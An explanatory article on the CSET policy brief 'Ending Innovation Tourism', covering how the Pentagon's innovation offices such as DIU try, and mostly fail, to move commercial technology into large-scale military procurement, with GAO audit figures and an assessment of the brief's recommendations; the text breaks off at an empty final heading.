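# "Ending Innovation Tourism": Melissa Flagg and Jack Corrigan on how the Pentagon adopts new technology

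## The 2021 report and how the Pentagon buys technology

*Ending Innovation Tourism*, by Melissa Flagg and Jack Corrigan, is a policy brief on how the US military adopts new technology. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published it in July 2021. Over the preceding decade, the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025) had opened a series of small offices, which Flagg and Corrigan call innovation offices, to find useful products at commercial technology companies and pay for trials of them. They concluded that the offices had made many contacts and delivered some useful tools, but had barely changed the ships, aircraft and other large equipment that make up most of the military's strength. They blamed the department's leaders for not connecting the offices to the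 officials who buy equipment, and made three recommendations that needed no new law.

Flagg and Corrigan used the term "innovation tourism" for the Pentagon's habit of visiting technology firms and giving them small research contracts without following up with large purchases. Two or three such contracts are welcome to a startup but don't bring in enough money to sustain it. Flagg and Corrigan objected to how little followed the visits, not to the visits themselves.

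Flagg became deputy assistant secretary of defense for research in October 2015 and held the post into 2016, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank she later advised. CSET's biography of Flagg describes the job as policy and oversight for the department's science and technology programs and its laboratories. Most innovation offices draw their money from those science and technology accounts, so the criticism came from someone who had overseen that funding. By 2021 she was a senior fellow at CSET. Corrigan was a research analyst there and had earlier covered federal technology and cybersecurity for the news site Nextgov.

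### Why the Pentagon went to Silicon Valley

In the decades after the Second World War, the federal government funded most American research and development, mostly through the military. In 1960, US national defense accounted for roughly a third of all research spending in the world. Universities, government laboratories and defense contractors did the work, and civilians later used some of the results, such as GPS and the internet. By 2018, the federal share of American research spending had fallen to 22 percent, and less than half of that went to defense.

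In the Stimson Center interview *The Defense Research Funding Environment*, Flagg said the federal share peaked at roughly 70 percent in the late 1960s and attributed its fall largely to the growth of industrial research. The Pentagon's own research budget stayed enormous, but the department lost its place as the main customer for new technology, and with it much of its influence over what engineers worked on.

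In *The Perils of Complacency*, a statement to a Senate subcommittee, the Harvard professor and former Pentagon official Ashton Carter (2000) calculated that the Pentagon had paid for one sixth of the Western world's research and development in 1980 but only one twelfth in 2000. He expected most future defense innovations to come from products that companies had developed for commercial reasons. Rivals could buy those products too, so the advantage would go to whichever military built them into its weapons soonest, and the United States would have to "run faster" than its opponents. It was badly placed to do so because commercial firms brought out new products every 18 months, while a Pentagon program could last 18 years. Carter repeated the argument in a 2001 book chapter with Marcel Lettre and Shane Smith, and Flagg and Corrigan took it as their starting point.

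Fourteen years later Carter was secretary of defense and could act on it. In an April 2015 lecture at Stanford, he announced the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, or DIUx, whose staff would scout for new technologies and build relationships with the firms behind them, according to the Department of Defense's *Carter Seeks Tech-sector Partnerships for Innovation*. He was the first defense secretary to visit Silicon Valley in almost 20 years. By May 2016 DIUx had met more than 500 entrepreneurs and firms and lined up money for nearly two dozen projects, Carter said in a speech that the Belfer Center published as *What's Next for DoD's First Start-Up*. In the same speech he conceded that the unit had shortcomings and relaunched it with new leaders who reported directly to him.

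One of those leaders, Christopher Kirchhoff (2023), recalls in *A Requiem for Defense Innovation* that the first DIUx had no way to sign contracts quickly. The second used the other transaction agreement, a contract largely exempt from federal procurement rules. DIUx's version took less than a month to close, and if the trial succeeded, any part of the military could buy the product without negotiating again. An early success was an app for planning the daily refueling flights of the air war against ISIS. DIUx delivered it in 132 days for $1.5 million, whereas a ten-year, $750 million program had failed to deliver one. Kirchhoff helped run the unit and is hardly a neutral judge of that comparison, but the Air Force was impressed enough to set up its own software factory under the app's project manager.

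The military services set up their own versions of DIUx. The Air Force announced AFWERX, its office for commercial technology, in 2017, and the Navy and Army had NavalX and the Army Applications Lab. In 2018 DIUx dropped the "experimental" from its name and became the permanent DIU. It also stopped reporting directly to the secretary of defense and came under the Pentagon's research chief, then Michael Griffin. According to Kirchhoff, Griffin had little regard for Silicon Valley's technology.

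As of March 2021, MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government, listed 28 Pentagon organizations whose job was to connect the military with private innovators. MITRE staff compiled the list, *Tap the Innovation Ecosystem*, partly because startups kept asking them which office to approach. Government buyers were confused too. In Government Executive (2019), Anne Laurent described an artificial intelligence startup that struggled to sell video-analysis software to an intelligence agency. The agency's staff either had not heard of the many government innovation hubs or could not use them.

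### How the Pentagon buys major equipment

Flagg and Corrigan sort military technology into platforms, systems and components. An Arleigh Burke-class destroyer is a platform, and its SPY-6 radar is one of its many systems. The radar's components include antennas and the transmit/receive modules that send out its signal and pick up the echo. Small technology companies mostly make components or software. The Pentagon mostly contracts for platforms and systems, and lets the companies that build them choose the components.

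That company is the prime contractor. Before it can start work, military officials spend a long time defining what they need, reviewing offers and choosing a winner. The prime then divides the job among subcontractors and is responsible for fitting their work together. Many of the larger purchases are programs of record, which are acquisition programs with their own managers and money appropriated by Congress. The Pentagon runs about a thousand of these programs at a time.

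A startup with a better radar module therefore has to persuade the radar's prime contractor to use it. But the startup can compete for its own contract if the officials in charge require an open architecture, which uses widely accepted standards so that parts from different makers fit together.

Program managers and their superiors, the program executive officers, have good reasons to be wary of new suppliers. They are responsible for delivering equipment on time, on budget and to specifications fixed in advance. An unfamiliar supplier puts all of that at risk, and managers aren't blamed for failing to consider what a startup offers. Prime contractors reason the same way when they pick subcontractors. As a result, five firms received about a third of the Pentagon's contract spending between fiscal 2016 and 2020.

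Some of this caution is justified. A company that builds a warship's radar must know the rest of the fleet's equipment, pass extensive testing and stay in business for decades to support the product. Flagg and Corrigan accepted this, and expected the established contractors to keep building the platforms, but they wanted newcomers' work built into them.

Many technology companies saw little reason to seek military contracts. Battlefield equipment has to meet performance standards far above commercial ones, and the military can take years to settle its requirements, sign a contract and evaluate the result. Dell, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle could afford to wait that long, but a startup with a year's cash usually cannot.

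### Research money and procurement money

Innovation offices were supposed to get around these obstacles, and the report mainly explains why they could do so only to a limited extent. It starts with how Congress divides the Pentagon's money. Funds for research, development, test and evaluation (RDT&E) are separate from procurement funds, which buy finished equipment. Innovation offices belong to the research chain of command and spend RDT&E funds. They can pay a company to adapt its product and test a prototype, which typically takes one to two years at DIU, but they cannot then order the product in the quantities that would keep the company in business.

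The large order has to come from a program manager, who works under a different chain of command and has a separate budget that the Pentagon set years earlier in its multi-year planning process. That manager may never have heard of the prototype. Innovation offices learn a great deal about which firms and products lead the commercial market. In 2021, however, they were not required to share this information with buyers, and buyers were not required to consult it when writing solicitations, so it spread through chance conversations and old friendships.

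The offices had to work with whichever military customers volunteered. A unit that volunteers is likely to have a problem with equipment it already owns, so the new product ends up attached to that equipment. Flagg and Corrigan call such products "bolt-ons" and compare them to changes a carmaker tries to make after the cars have left the assembly line. A part added late can make a system harder to maintain, expose it to cyberattack and interfere with its other parts. They make an exception for cheap, replaceable items that barely interact with other equipment, such as small commercial drones and wearable devices with software to detect illness, both DIU projects.

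Flagg and Corrigan are probably too hard on additions to old equipment. Carter told the Senate in 2000 that military innovation by then consisted largely of putting new capabilities into existing types of ships, aircraft and vehicles, and that the real gains came from linking them together. A destroyer serves for decades, so most of the fleet has already been delivered and can only be changed afterward. A new radar or targeting program can change what an old ship can do. Whether a product was added to existing equipment matters less than how many units received it and whether the program's own managers planned for it and will maintain it.

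The report also draws too sharp a line between research and procurement. Programs of record spend research money too, because the RDT&E account pays for engineering new weapons as well as for laboratory science. Carter estimated in 2000 that 88 percent of the Pentagon's research and development spending went to development, much of it on mature systems. An innovation office and a program manager may therefore both spend RDT&E funds, but on different projects and for different bosses. Their separate chains of command, and the absence of any duty to cooperate, explain the problem better than the type of money alone.

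From 2016 DIUx reported directly to the secretary of defense, but it still had to find someone else to pay for large purchases. This suggests that even an office with access to the top needs a buyer with a budget. The evidence is weak, though, because Carter left office eight months after the relaunch, and Kirchhoff notes that Carter's three innovation bodies together had little more than a hundred people.

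After a successful prototype, DIU once awarded a cloud-computing contract with a ceiling of $950 million on behalf of US Transportation Command. Oracle, which had not competed for the work, filed a protest, and the Pentagon cut the contract to $65 million before the government's auditors had ruled on it. Kirchhoff writes that the reasons for the cut are still in dispute. DIU had managed to award a large contract, and the department then shrank it, which fits Flagg and Corrigan's view of where the trouble lay.

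"This is not a failure of the offices themselves," Flagg and Corrigan wrote, and they repeated the point several times. The offices had largely carried out the strategy that leaders gave them, and DIU's director, Michael Brown, had said in 2020 that the unit was "just scratching the surface" of the problem. More money would not have been enough either, because "a research office cannot perform a procurement job," according to the summary.

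The argument about structure is stronger than the one about results, because reporting lines and funding accounts are public. It was harder to establish how much technology had reached the field, since the offices disclosed little about what they had developed and who had bought it. Flagg and Corrigan presented their conclusions about results as inferences from public information, chiefly DIU's annual report for 2020. Two years later Kirchhoff, who had every reason to judge the offices favorably, reached much the same conclusion. He found that they had achieved striking successes on a small scale but had brought no real change in how the Pentagon buys large systems.

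The report's call for integration is in some tension with Flagg's views on coordination. In the Stimson Center interview, she defended the military's decentralized research as an asset in wartime, when no one can predict which ideas will be needed, and warned against streamlining it for efficiency. The two positions are compatible if the offices stay free to explore in their own ways and the new obligations apply only to what happens with their findings. Flagg and Corrigan lean toward this arrangement in the report, where they acknowledge that independence lets the offices take risks.

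The defense press covered the report promptly and favorably, mostly summarizing it rather than scrutinizing it. Breaking Defense's *To Transform Tech, DoD Must Stop Being An 'Innovation Tourist'* focused on why buyers prefer contractors they trust, and Politico's national security newsletter reported the main finding in *The Pentagon's Problem With New Tech*. Nextgov, Corrigan's former employer, interviewed him for *DOD Wants Emerging Tech But Acts Like an Innovation Tourist, Report Says*. He said the most critical recommendation was to require buyers to show how they had used the innovation offices' market intelligence or explain why they had not.

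## How to tell whether an innovation office changes what the military fields

Flagg and Corrigan's main figures are about money. DIU received $66.9 million for fiscal 2021, just under 0.03 percent of the Pentagon's acquisition budget of about $248 billion ($137 billion for procurement and $111 billion for RDT&E). The science and technology accounts alone held $16.9 billion, about 250 times DIU's funding.

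They also added up what the Pentagon paid its contractors from fiscal 2016 through 2020, using data from Bloomberg Government. Hundreds of thousands of vendors received a total of $1.86 trillion. Lockheed Martin, Boeing, Raytheon, General Dynamics and Northrop Grumman received $630 billion of it, or 34 percent. The top 25 firms received $947 billion, or 51 percent, and the top 500 received $1.45 trillion.

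The budget figure shows that DIU could not re-equip the military by itself, and the contract figures show how concentrated the market was, but neither can show whether a new technology reached a ship or a squadron. Contract totals are especially poor evidence of this because they credit the money to the firm that holds the contract. If Raytheon bought a startup's radar module and built it into the SPY-6, Flagg and Corrigan would have the outcome they wanted, but the payment would still appear under Raytheon's name. The contents of the top five firms' products could change completely while their share stayed at a third.

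Flagg and Corrigan could only infer that the innovation offices had moved a limited number of technologies into large-scale procurement, and that a fraction of those had reached the field.

### Two success rates from the same data

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, later analyzed DIU's records for fiscal years 2016 through 2023 in *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025). In those years DIU awarded 450 prototype agreements, and 62 of them led to production awards. The government obligated (legally committed) about $1.7 billion for the prototypes, and more than 90 percent of it came from DIU's partners, mostly the services and commands that wanted the product.

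DIU's own budget is a poor guide to its reach, since partners put in more than nine dollars for every dollar of DIU's. Even so, $1.7 billion over eight years is about $210 million a year, less than a tenth of one percent of an acquisition budget the size of fiscal 2021's. The partners' money is some evidence of demand, because commands with other uses for it chose to spend it on trials, but it doesn't show that they will field the technology.

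Dividing 62 by 450 gives a success rate of about 14 percent. DIU reports 51 percent because it leaves out work in progress and counts by project. About half of the projects with at least one completed prototype agreement led to production. (GAO's summary describes the 51 percent as a share of completed prototypes, but the main text of the audit refers to projects.) The distinction matters because DIU often hires several companies to work on the same problem. If four companies build prototypes and one wins a production contract, the project counts as a success even though the other three prototypes did not lead to production.

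The 14 percent rate is too harsh because unfinished prototypes are counted as failures. DIU awarded 171 of the 450 agreements in fiscal 2022 and 2023. A prototype takes a year or two, so many of those companies were still working when the count ended. Without those two years of awards, the rate would be 62 out of 279, or 22 percent. This correction is rough because a few of the recent prototypes may have finished early and some of the older ones may still find a buyer.

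DIU's rate has kept rising, according to newer figures. Edwards (2022) reported the fiscal 2021 figures in *DIU Reports 31% Rise in Awarded Prototype Other Transaction Contracts*, and Douglas Beck, then DIU's director, gave Congress the fiscal 2024 figures in *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture* (2025).

| Fiscal year | Prototype agreements awarded | Transitions | DIU's cumulative transition rate |
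|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 72 | 8 | 41% |
| 2022 | 81 | 17 | 47% |
| 2023 | 90 | 10 | 51% |
| 2024 | 81 | 13 | 56% |

Adding fiscal 2024 to GAO's totals gives 75 transitions from 531 agreements, which is still about 14 percent, though DIU's own rate rose by five points that year. DIU's rate also rose in fiscal 2023, even though the number of transitions fell from 17 to 10. A cumulative rate can rise when a company that finished its prototype years ago finally finds a buyer, so it's a weak guide to how an office is doing now.

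DIU responded to the 2023 drop in transitions by pointing out that one of that year's ten was a Navy contract worth up to $350 million, according to Defense News' *Pentagon technology hub sees lower transition rate, higher value deals* (2024). That was a reasonable answer, because a simple count gives that contract the same weight as a small data subscription.

### What DIU counts as a transition

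Neither rate measures use at scale, because a transition means only that a contract was signed. In the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report*, a transition occurs when a company successfully completes a prototype and the work results in a production or service contract with any part of the US government, military or civilian. These contracts include framework agreements, which let the government place orders later, and listings on the General Services Administration schedule, a catalog from which federal agencies can buy at agreed prices. A product can be listed there before anyone has ordered it.

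Production contracts are still a better measure than the one DIU started with. According to the same annual report, DIU in its first phase measured success by the volume of interest from companies and the military, which is close to a definition of innovation tourism. A production contract at least requires a buyer's signature. DIU tracks these contracts because investors treat them as a sign of future revenue.

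The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, set a harder test: whether new entrants reach "recurring revenue at scale." Its *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* (2025) repeated the board's 2023 finding that the Pentagon had no repeatable process for bringing them to that point. A single production contract doesn't meet that standard. Revenue shows whether a supplier can survive, but not whether troops use its product, since it can earn revenue from software that few units open.

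Contract values need the same caution. The combined value of DIU's production awards, more than $5.5 billion, is a ceiling, the most the government could spend under those contracts. In its annual report, DIU calls the sum a "total value" in one place and a ceiling in another. When Vannevar Labs (2024), a defense startup, announced its move from a DIU prototype to production, it gave a ceiling of $99 million, of which the government had obligated $16 million.

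The gap between a contract's ceiling and the money obligated can be much wider. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (2026) reported ten new awards on which officials had obligated $50 million, less than one percent of the total ceiling. The rest depended on Congress funding it in the new fiscal year. Such a ceiling may turn into real orders or may shrink, as the ceiling on DIU's cloud-computing contract did.

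### What happened after the prototypes

GAO's auditors looked closely at six DIU projects. They chose larger ones at different stages, so the six don't represent DIU's work as a whole, but they show how many different outcomes can be called a "transition."

The clearest case of fielding is a small undersea vehicle that finds and identifies objects on the ocean floor. It replaces an older model in the Navy's mine-hunting fleet, and the Navy itself is the buyer. Two companies completed prototypes in 2019, and in 2023 one of them, the shipbuilder Huntington Ingalls Industries, received the $350 million production contract that DIU cited. The four years between prototype and contract were long enough to ruin a startup with a year's cash, but Huntington Ingalls could wait because it is an established defense contractor. The project is therefore better evidence that DIU can bring in new equipment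 than that it can bring in new companies.

Cyber Threat Telemetry was a far smaller project, with $3.4 million in obligations. Four companies supplied commercial data that could help US Cyber Command track hackers. All four had finished by early 2023, and three had production awards by September 2024. According to documents from before the first award, Cyber Command was prepared to pay for both the prototypes and what came after, which probably explains much of the speed. DIU's list of ten transitions for fiscal 2023 counts this project twice, once for each company that had a contract by then, so the list represents fewer than ten separate military problems solved.

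The Blended Wing Body project is harder to classify. The Air Force paid all $52.2 million for design work on an aircraft whose wings and fuselage merge into one shape, which could make it up to 30 percent more efficient. Two companies completed their agreements by 2024, and one moved on to an Air Force contract for further prototyping. GAO's table lists this step as "transitioned," but no squadron had the aircraft, and more prototyping shouldn't count as a transition under DIU's own definition. But it is the only one of these three projects that could produce a new platform, the kind of change Flagg and Corrigan cared about most. A measure that rewards quick production contracts would favor the data subscriptions over it.

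Products can also be useful without any transition. In a project called Harmonious Rook, companies analyzed commercial data to detect deliberate disruption of GPS. Officials told GAO in late 2024 that three of the four prototypes were already supplying data to operations in several organizations, though the work was still under prototype agreements.

None of these outcomes shows what the military would have bought without DIU. The Navy needed to replace its undersea vehicles anyway. The best evidence that DIU made a difference comes from the military partner in Harmonious Rook, who told the auditors that the industry was changing so fast that judging the market and picking the right company would have been difficult without DIU's help. The partner liked the service and so isn't a neutral source, but the statement does bear on what would have happened without DIU.

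### Speed and acceptable failure

DIU aims to award a prototype agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a company's proposal. GAO found that 85 percent of awards missed the 90-day limit and that the average was about 172 days. The average rose from 137 days in fiscal 2021 to 197 by fiscal 2023, according to *Defense Innovation Unit Transitioned 10 Commercial Prototypes to DOD Users* (Edwards, 2024). Kirchhoff's recollection that DIUx closed agreements in less than a month may well be accurate for the early ones, but not for the years that followed.

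DIU officials told the auditors that they had looked into the causes and decided to keep the target as an ideal, but accepted that they would not meet it soon. William Russell, the GAO director responsible for the audit, still said in DefenseScoop's *Watchdog spotlights need for clear metrics to assess DIU’s impacts* that DIU had shown it could prototype and deliver commercial technology quickly. That is fair by the standards of military procurement. But the wait for an award is only the first delay. For the undersea vehicle, the delay after the prototype was many times longer than any delay before it.

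DIU officials also defended the transition rate. They told GAO that about 50 percent represented a reasonable amount of risk, because a project can fall short for many reasons. For example, a prototype may work, but the program office may have trouble finding long-term funding.

The first part of this defense is sound. An office whose job is to try unproven products should expect some of them to fail, and one that reported a rate of 95 percent would probably be choosing projects that the services could have handled alone. The example about funding is less reassuring. The military learns something at modest cost when a prototype fails its tests, but a prototype that works and gets no funding is the problem Flagg and Corrigan described. DIU's rate doesn't show whether most of the other half failed technically, which would mean DIU is doing its job, or worked but lacked a buyer, which would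 mean the department is wasting successful trials.

It's also hard to judge whether a rate is reasonable without a target set in advance. DIU set a target for transitions in some years but not others, and GAO found that three of DIU's five performance goals lacked measurable targets. GAO recommended measurable goals for the strategy DIU adopted in 2023, which emphasizes large-scale use. DIU agreed, and in May 2025 it promised quantitative targets for its fiscal 2026 assessment. As of August 2026, GAO still listed all six of the audit's recommendations as open.

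By then DIU had changed considerably. Vincent (2026), in *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes 'leave of absence'*, reported that West, as director, had reduced its seven technology portfolios to three, centered on drones, autonomous warfare and "kill webs" (networks that connect sensors to weapons). Metz took over as acting director in October 2026. Readers will learn little about either period from a rate that combines projects from before and after the change.

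### The same problem across the Pentagon

DIU accounts for a small part of the Pentagon's use of other transaction agreements. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that in fiscal 2024 the department obligated more than $16 billion through such agreements for prototypes and $2 billion for production. The production amount is about 12 percent of the prototype amount. That percentage is not a success rate, and its similarity to the 14 percent for DIU is a coincidence.

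The main problem with the $2 billion figure is that it leaves out most routes into production. After a successful prototype, the Pentagon can also buy the product through an ordinary contract under federal procurement rules. It often prefers to, because those contracts give it more insight into costs and more power to cancel. Of 18 weapon projects that GAO examined, ten had switched to ordinary contracts or planned to. The Army, for instance, used other transaction agreements in 2018 and 2019 to develop vehicles for short-notice air defense. It had equipped a battalion by fiscal 2024 and bought the remaining vehicles under an ordinary contract, so the $2 billion does not include what it spent on them.

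Another two of the 18 projects don't use production agreements. The Space Development Agency launches satellites with a five-year design life and replaces them with improved versions, all under prototype agreements. It planned to field more than 100 by 2026. In the spending data, these working satellites look like prototypes that never reached production. Prototype and production spending in the same year also mostly cover different projects, since the production money of 2024 mostly pays for systems prototyped in earlier years.

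A production agreement can also be a poor sign of success. The Army gave Microsoft one for augmented-reality headsets. It was worth up to $21.9 billion, about four times the combined ceiling of all DIU's production awards through fiscal 2023. The headsets had hardware and software problems, and the Army reduced the program. By April 2025, the Army had obligated about $1.4 billion and was planning a new competition for a redesigned version.

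The Pentagon spent billions of dollars on prototypes in fiscal 2023, but it does not systematically track one main outcome, the ordinary contracts that follow them. For that year's report to Congress, it asked contracting officials to list these contracts by hand, and they listed 48. GAO found that only seven were ordinary production contracts and that most of the others were other transaction agreements. Officials explained that they had accidentally left a field out of the data request.

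GAO recommended a proper tracking system, and the Pentagon agreed, but as of January 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open. The recommendation covers only production contracts awarded under a special authority that lets the Pentagon skip a new competition after a successful prototype. A system that tracked only those contracts would omit the ten weapon projects that moved to ordinary contracts, which did not use the authority because they needed more development first.

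The Pentagon also doesn't know how much of the money in other transaction agreements went to nontraditional vendors. From fiscal 2021 through 2024, about 94 percent of it went to agreements with significant participation by these vendors, but that can mean a startup leading the project or one supplying a key part to Lockheed Martin.

### What an assessor should ask

To tell whether an innovation office changed what the military fields, an assessor should first look at who bought the equipment. A contract with the service that operates the equipment, signed by the office responsible for maintaining it, is much stronger evidence than a catalog listing or an order from the unit that volunteered for the trial. Beck told Congress that every DIU project now needs a "pathway to scale," meaning a partnership with a service or another organization able to buy in quantity. That requirement improves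 the odds of finding a buyer, but naming a partner at the start doesn't guarantee a purchase, so an assessor should check whether the partner eventually paid.

It also matters which funds paid for the product, and for how long. Whether the buyer has put the product into its own budget for future years is a better sign than the type of funds, since programs of record spend research money too. The military partner on one project, software for finding battlefield targets, had budgeted for it in future years before DIU accepted the project, and a production agreement followed in 2024. By contrast, a one-time award of $16.8 million from a special fund allowed a company to get new cameras for the air defenses around Washington fielded years earlier than planned. The cameras are an improvement, but someone will have to find the money to maintain them.

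Quantity is the simplest measure but the one least often published. Neither GAO's audit nor DIU's annual report says how many of the undersea vehicles the Navy ordered. The Pentagon has been more forthcoming about cheap drones. Edwards (2026), in *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II*, reported that the Pentagon had accepted a first batch under its bulk-buying program and had shipped nearly 2,000 more to the services. Units delivered are better evidence than contracts signed, though delivery counts don't distinguish drones in a warehouse from drones a platoon trains with. For software, the share of potential users who have it is more informative than the number of copies. Beck testified that the Air Force was installing a DIU-backed flight simulator at all of its pilot training bases, a claim an auditor could check base by base.

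Finally, the assessor should ask which major system the product changed. Drones and data subscriptions can be valuable without changing one, but Flagg and Corrigan's complaint was about ships, aircraft and the large systems they carry. One of DIU's ten transitions for fiscal 2023 does seem to involve a change to such a system. It is software that lets large numbers of long-range weapons coordinate in flight and react to air defenses. DIU explains why such software has to be part of a weapon's design but does not name a weapon that uses it.

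## Carrying out the report's three recommendations

Flagg and Corrigan meant their recommendations as short-term measures, because they did not expect an overhaul of military buying within the next decade.

### Shared goals and a single entry point

Flagg and Corrigan wanted the Pentagon's leaders to adopt two goals. The first was to learn what commercial technology can do and share that knowledge with buyers, and the second was to get the best of that technology into programs of record. Leaders would then define what each organization, from DIU to the program executive officers, had to contribute and adjust its powers to match. They would also disclose more about the innovation offices' work and give vendors one place to start.

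Neither goal has a numerical target or a deadline, and the one about programs of record is easy to meet without wide adoption. The Pentagon's research office already uses a similar measure. It funds prototypes for needs that several services share, and counts a project as a success when its prototype moves to a service's program of record. By that count, 42 of 50 projects succeeded in fiscal 2023, according to GAO's *Defense Research and Engineering* (2026). But in the largest of these funding programs, the services typically pay at least half the cost, so a likely buyer has agreed to the idea before work begins. As with DIU's transitions, a program can also take over a prototype and then buy very few copies.

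A single entry point could help because startups waste time looking for the right office, and offices unknowingly duplicate each other's work. Flagg and Corrigan cite Gilman Louie, who once ran In-Q-Tel, the intelligence agencies' venture capital firm. Louie thought a little competition among such organizations was useful but warned that a lot of it, done poorly, could hurt the reputation of them all. But a single entry point could also become a bottleneck. A company that one office turns away today can try another, and it would lose that chance if one official decided for everyone. An entry point that only directs companies to the right office would avoid this problem.

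DIU has since gained much of the coordinating role the recommendation implies. In 2021 its director reported to the Pentagon's research chief. The director later told the House Armed Services Committee that Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, had moved DIU directly under himself in April 2023. Congress put the change into law in December 2023. Under title 10, section 4127 of the U.S. Code, the director reports to the secretary "without intervening authority." DIU must also coordinate other organizations' work on commercial technology and serve as the main contact for startups and investors.

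The law helps less with the large systems that Flagg and Corrigan cared about. DIU's duty to coordinate procurement and fielding applies to "nontraditional capabilities," which Congress defined as solutions that depend only minimally on equipment already in the field. A cheap drone fits that definition, but a component inside a destroyer's radar doesn't. DIU has a broader duty to speed up the adoption of commercial technology, but no power over the program managers who would have to adopt it.

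To carry out its new role, DIU formed the Defense Innovation Community of Entities (DICE) in December 2023. By October 2024, 32 of the more than 100 Pentagon organizations that work on innovation had taken part. An earlier group of this kind had broken up, partly because it lacked clear leadership. DIU led DICE, which had four working groups on military demand, relations with industry, shared digital tools and recruitment.

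In its 2025 audit of DIU, GAO found that DICE followed six of eight leading practices for collaboration but had no process for assessing its progress. The recruitment group, for example, planned a common "certification and badging" program, but nearly three months later its members were unclear on what either word meant. DIU promised a plan with metrics by March 2025. GAO's recommendation on this was among the six still open in August 2026.

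In a January 2026 Department of War memo to senior leaders, *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "a maze of competing front doors." Vendors now have two official entry points. Under the memo, a new body called the Mission Engineering and Integration Activity tells industry which military problems need solving. DIU looks for products that companies have already built and helps program offices adopt them.

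Jack Shanahan, the retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, was not sure companies would find this any clearer. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI* (2026), he asked whether they should approach the technology chief, the chief's new action group, one of the six organizations underneath or all of them. But the Reagan Institute, a policy group, raised the Pentagon's grade for "customer clarity" from D+ to B-, according to GovCIO Media's *Pentagon Policy Reforms Boost Innovation Base, Report Finds* (2026). Its policy director said the grade reflected stated intentions and expected funding, so it is weak evidence that companies found the Pentagon easier to deal with.

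### Use the market intelligence or explain why not

The recommendation on market intelligence is the most forceful of the three because it would require buyers to change how they work. Innovation offices would record their dealings with companies and their market assessments in a searchable system open to the whole department. Program managers and program executive officers would have to use that information when writing solicitations, or justify in writing why they had not. Performance reviews and promotions for both groups would depend partly on how well they cooperated with each other.

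In an interview when the report was released, Corrigan called this the most critical recommendation and put the database ahead of the duty to use it. He thought the Pentagon could do most of this alone but that Congress might help with sharing intelligence. Flagg and Corrigan also expected better-informed buyers to save money, because they could stop contractors from starting research on things that companies already sell.

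To see how the rule would work, suppose the Navy wants software that helps a destroyer's radar tell small drones from birds. DIU has met a dozen companies in this field and tested two of their products on the coast. Its staff enter the results in the database, along with each product's price and the computers it needs. Six months later, the radar's program manager begins drafting a solicitation, searches the database and finds that one product detects drones at twice the range the draft requires. DIU's staff explain that the software needs a standard data feed from the radar. The manager raises the required range and adds a clause requiring the prime contractor to provide the feed to other suppliers. The startup that makes the software can now compete for the work, or the prime contractor can hire it as a subcontractor.

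The manager may also have a good reason to say no. Perhaps neither product has passed the Navy's shipboard tests, and waiting for the tests would delay the radar by a year. The manager writes down the reason, so DIU learns which test to arrange next.

But the same rule could easily become a paperwork exercise. A manager could finish the draft, ask an assistant to search the database on the last afternoon, and paste in a sentence from the previous solicitation about the lack of mature products. The sentence would be accurate, since few startups can get software through shipboard testing before the Navy shows any interest in buying it. The contracting staff who file the form wouldn't know enough about radar to object. Another manager might add a fashionable feature that the ship doesn't need, just to avoid writing a justification. Startups might also tell DIU less if they knew that officials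 from a thousand programs could read it.

A lot depends on who reads the explanations, and Flagg and Corrigan didn't say who should. A reviewer with technical knowledge and the power to send back a solicitation could check a sample each year and ask the rejected companies whether anyone had called them. The promotion criteria need similar care, because if the Pentagon counts database searches, staff will run more of them to raise their count.

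Officials already had to research the market before drafting certain solicitations and program requirements, as Flagg and Corrigan acknowledge in an endnote. Their rule would require officials to consult the innovation offices' findings as well, an addition that looks modest and fairly cheap. But there is reason to doubt it would be effective, because the older requirement was in force when Flagg and Corrigan found that buyers had little incentive to learn from those offices.

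Neither the 2023 law on DIU nor the Department of War's January 2026 memo contains a "use it or explain" rule. The law places duties on DIU and its director but none on program managers. The memo makes DIU's expertise "available" to program offices, which can decline it without giving a reason. But it requires the officials in charge of acquisition portfolios to set aside money, from the fiscal 2028 budget onward, for adding new technology to their systems, which gives them a reason to look for it.

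Hegseth adopted a rule of this type for data. Any part of the Pentagon that refuses a data request from the Chief Digital and AI Office must justify the refusal to the technology chief within seven days, Breaking Defense reported. The technology chief then resolves the matter or takes it to the deputy secretary. A rule for program managers would also need a deadline and a named official who can act when a justification is weak.

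The database was also slow to arrive. In late 2024, DIU officials told GAO that the innovation offices kept their company contacts in different systems that did not easily exchange information. A DICE working group was still planning to compare the available tools and recommend some.

### Getting startups and prime contractors to work together

A better-written solicitation won't help a startup that refuses to work with the prime contractor. According to Flagg and Corrigan, many small companies were afraid to because they had had bad experiences or had heard that large contractors would steal their intellectual property. The primes also worried about newcomers, who often had unrealistic expectations about specifications, profit margins and timelines. Bringing the two sides together was not part of the innovation offices' mission, and they did little of it.

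Flagg and Corrigan suggested three kinds of "safe spaces." The Pentagon could set up consortia around a basic technology such as artificial intelligence, quantum computing or synthetic biology. It could fund prize challenges jointly with a single prime contractor. Contractors could also run accelerators, which are training and support programs for young companies that lack the resources to approach a prime or a federal agency with confidence.

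This is the least developed of the recommendations. Flagg and Corrigan don't explain what would make these settings safe, and some of them could increase the risk. A prime that runs an accelerator sees every participating company's ideas early. A jointly funded challenge could be safer if the terms were right. For the radar software, the prime could supply recorded radar data, and each startup could run its program on its own computers and return only the results. The prime would learn which program worked best without seeing the code, and the startup would learn how demanding the Navy's standards are before signing anything. The companies would still have to agree in advance who owns any improvements they make together.

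Congress came close to this recommendation in the 2023 law, which requires DIU's director to support research partnerships among companies, universities, nonprofits and federal agencies. The director can fund a partnership, join it or introduce new members, and must report on the results every year. But under the definition in the U.S. Code, a partnership could consist of a university and a federal laboratory, without a startup or a prime contractor. The intellectual property provisions cover licensing the government's inventions to the partners, but don't protect a startup's inventions from a larger partner.

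### Flagg's second study

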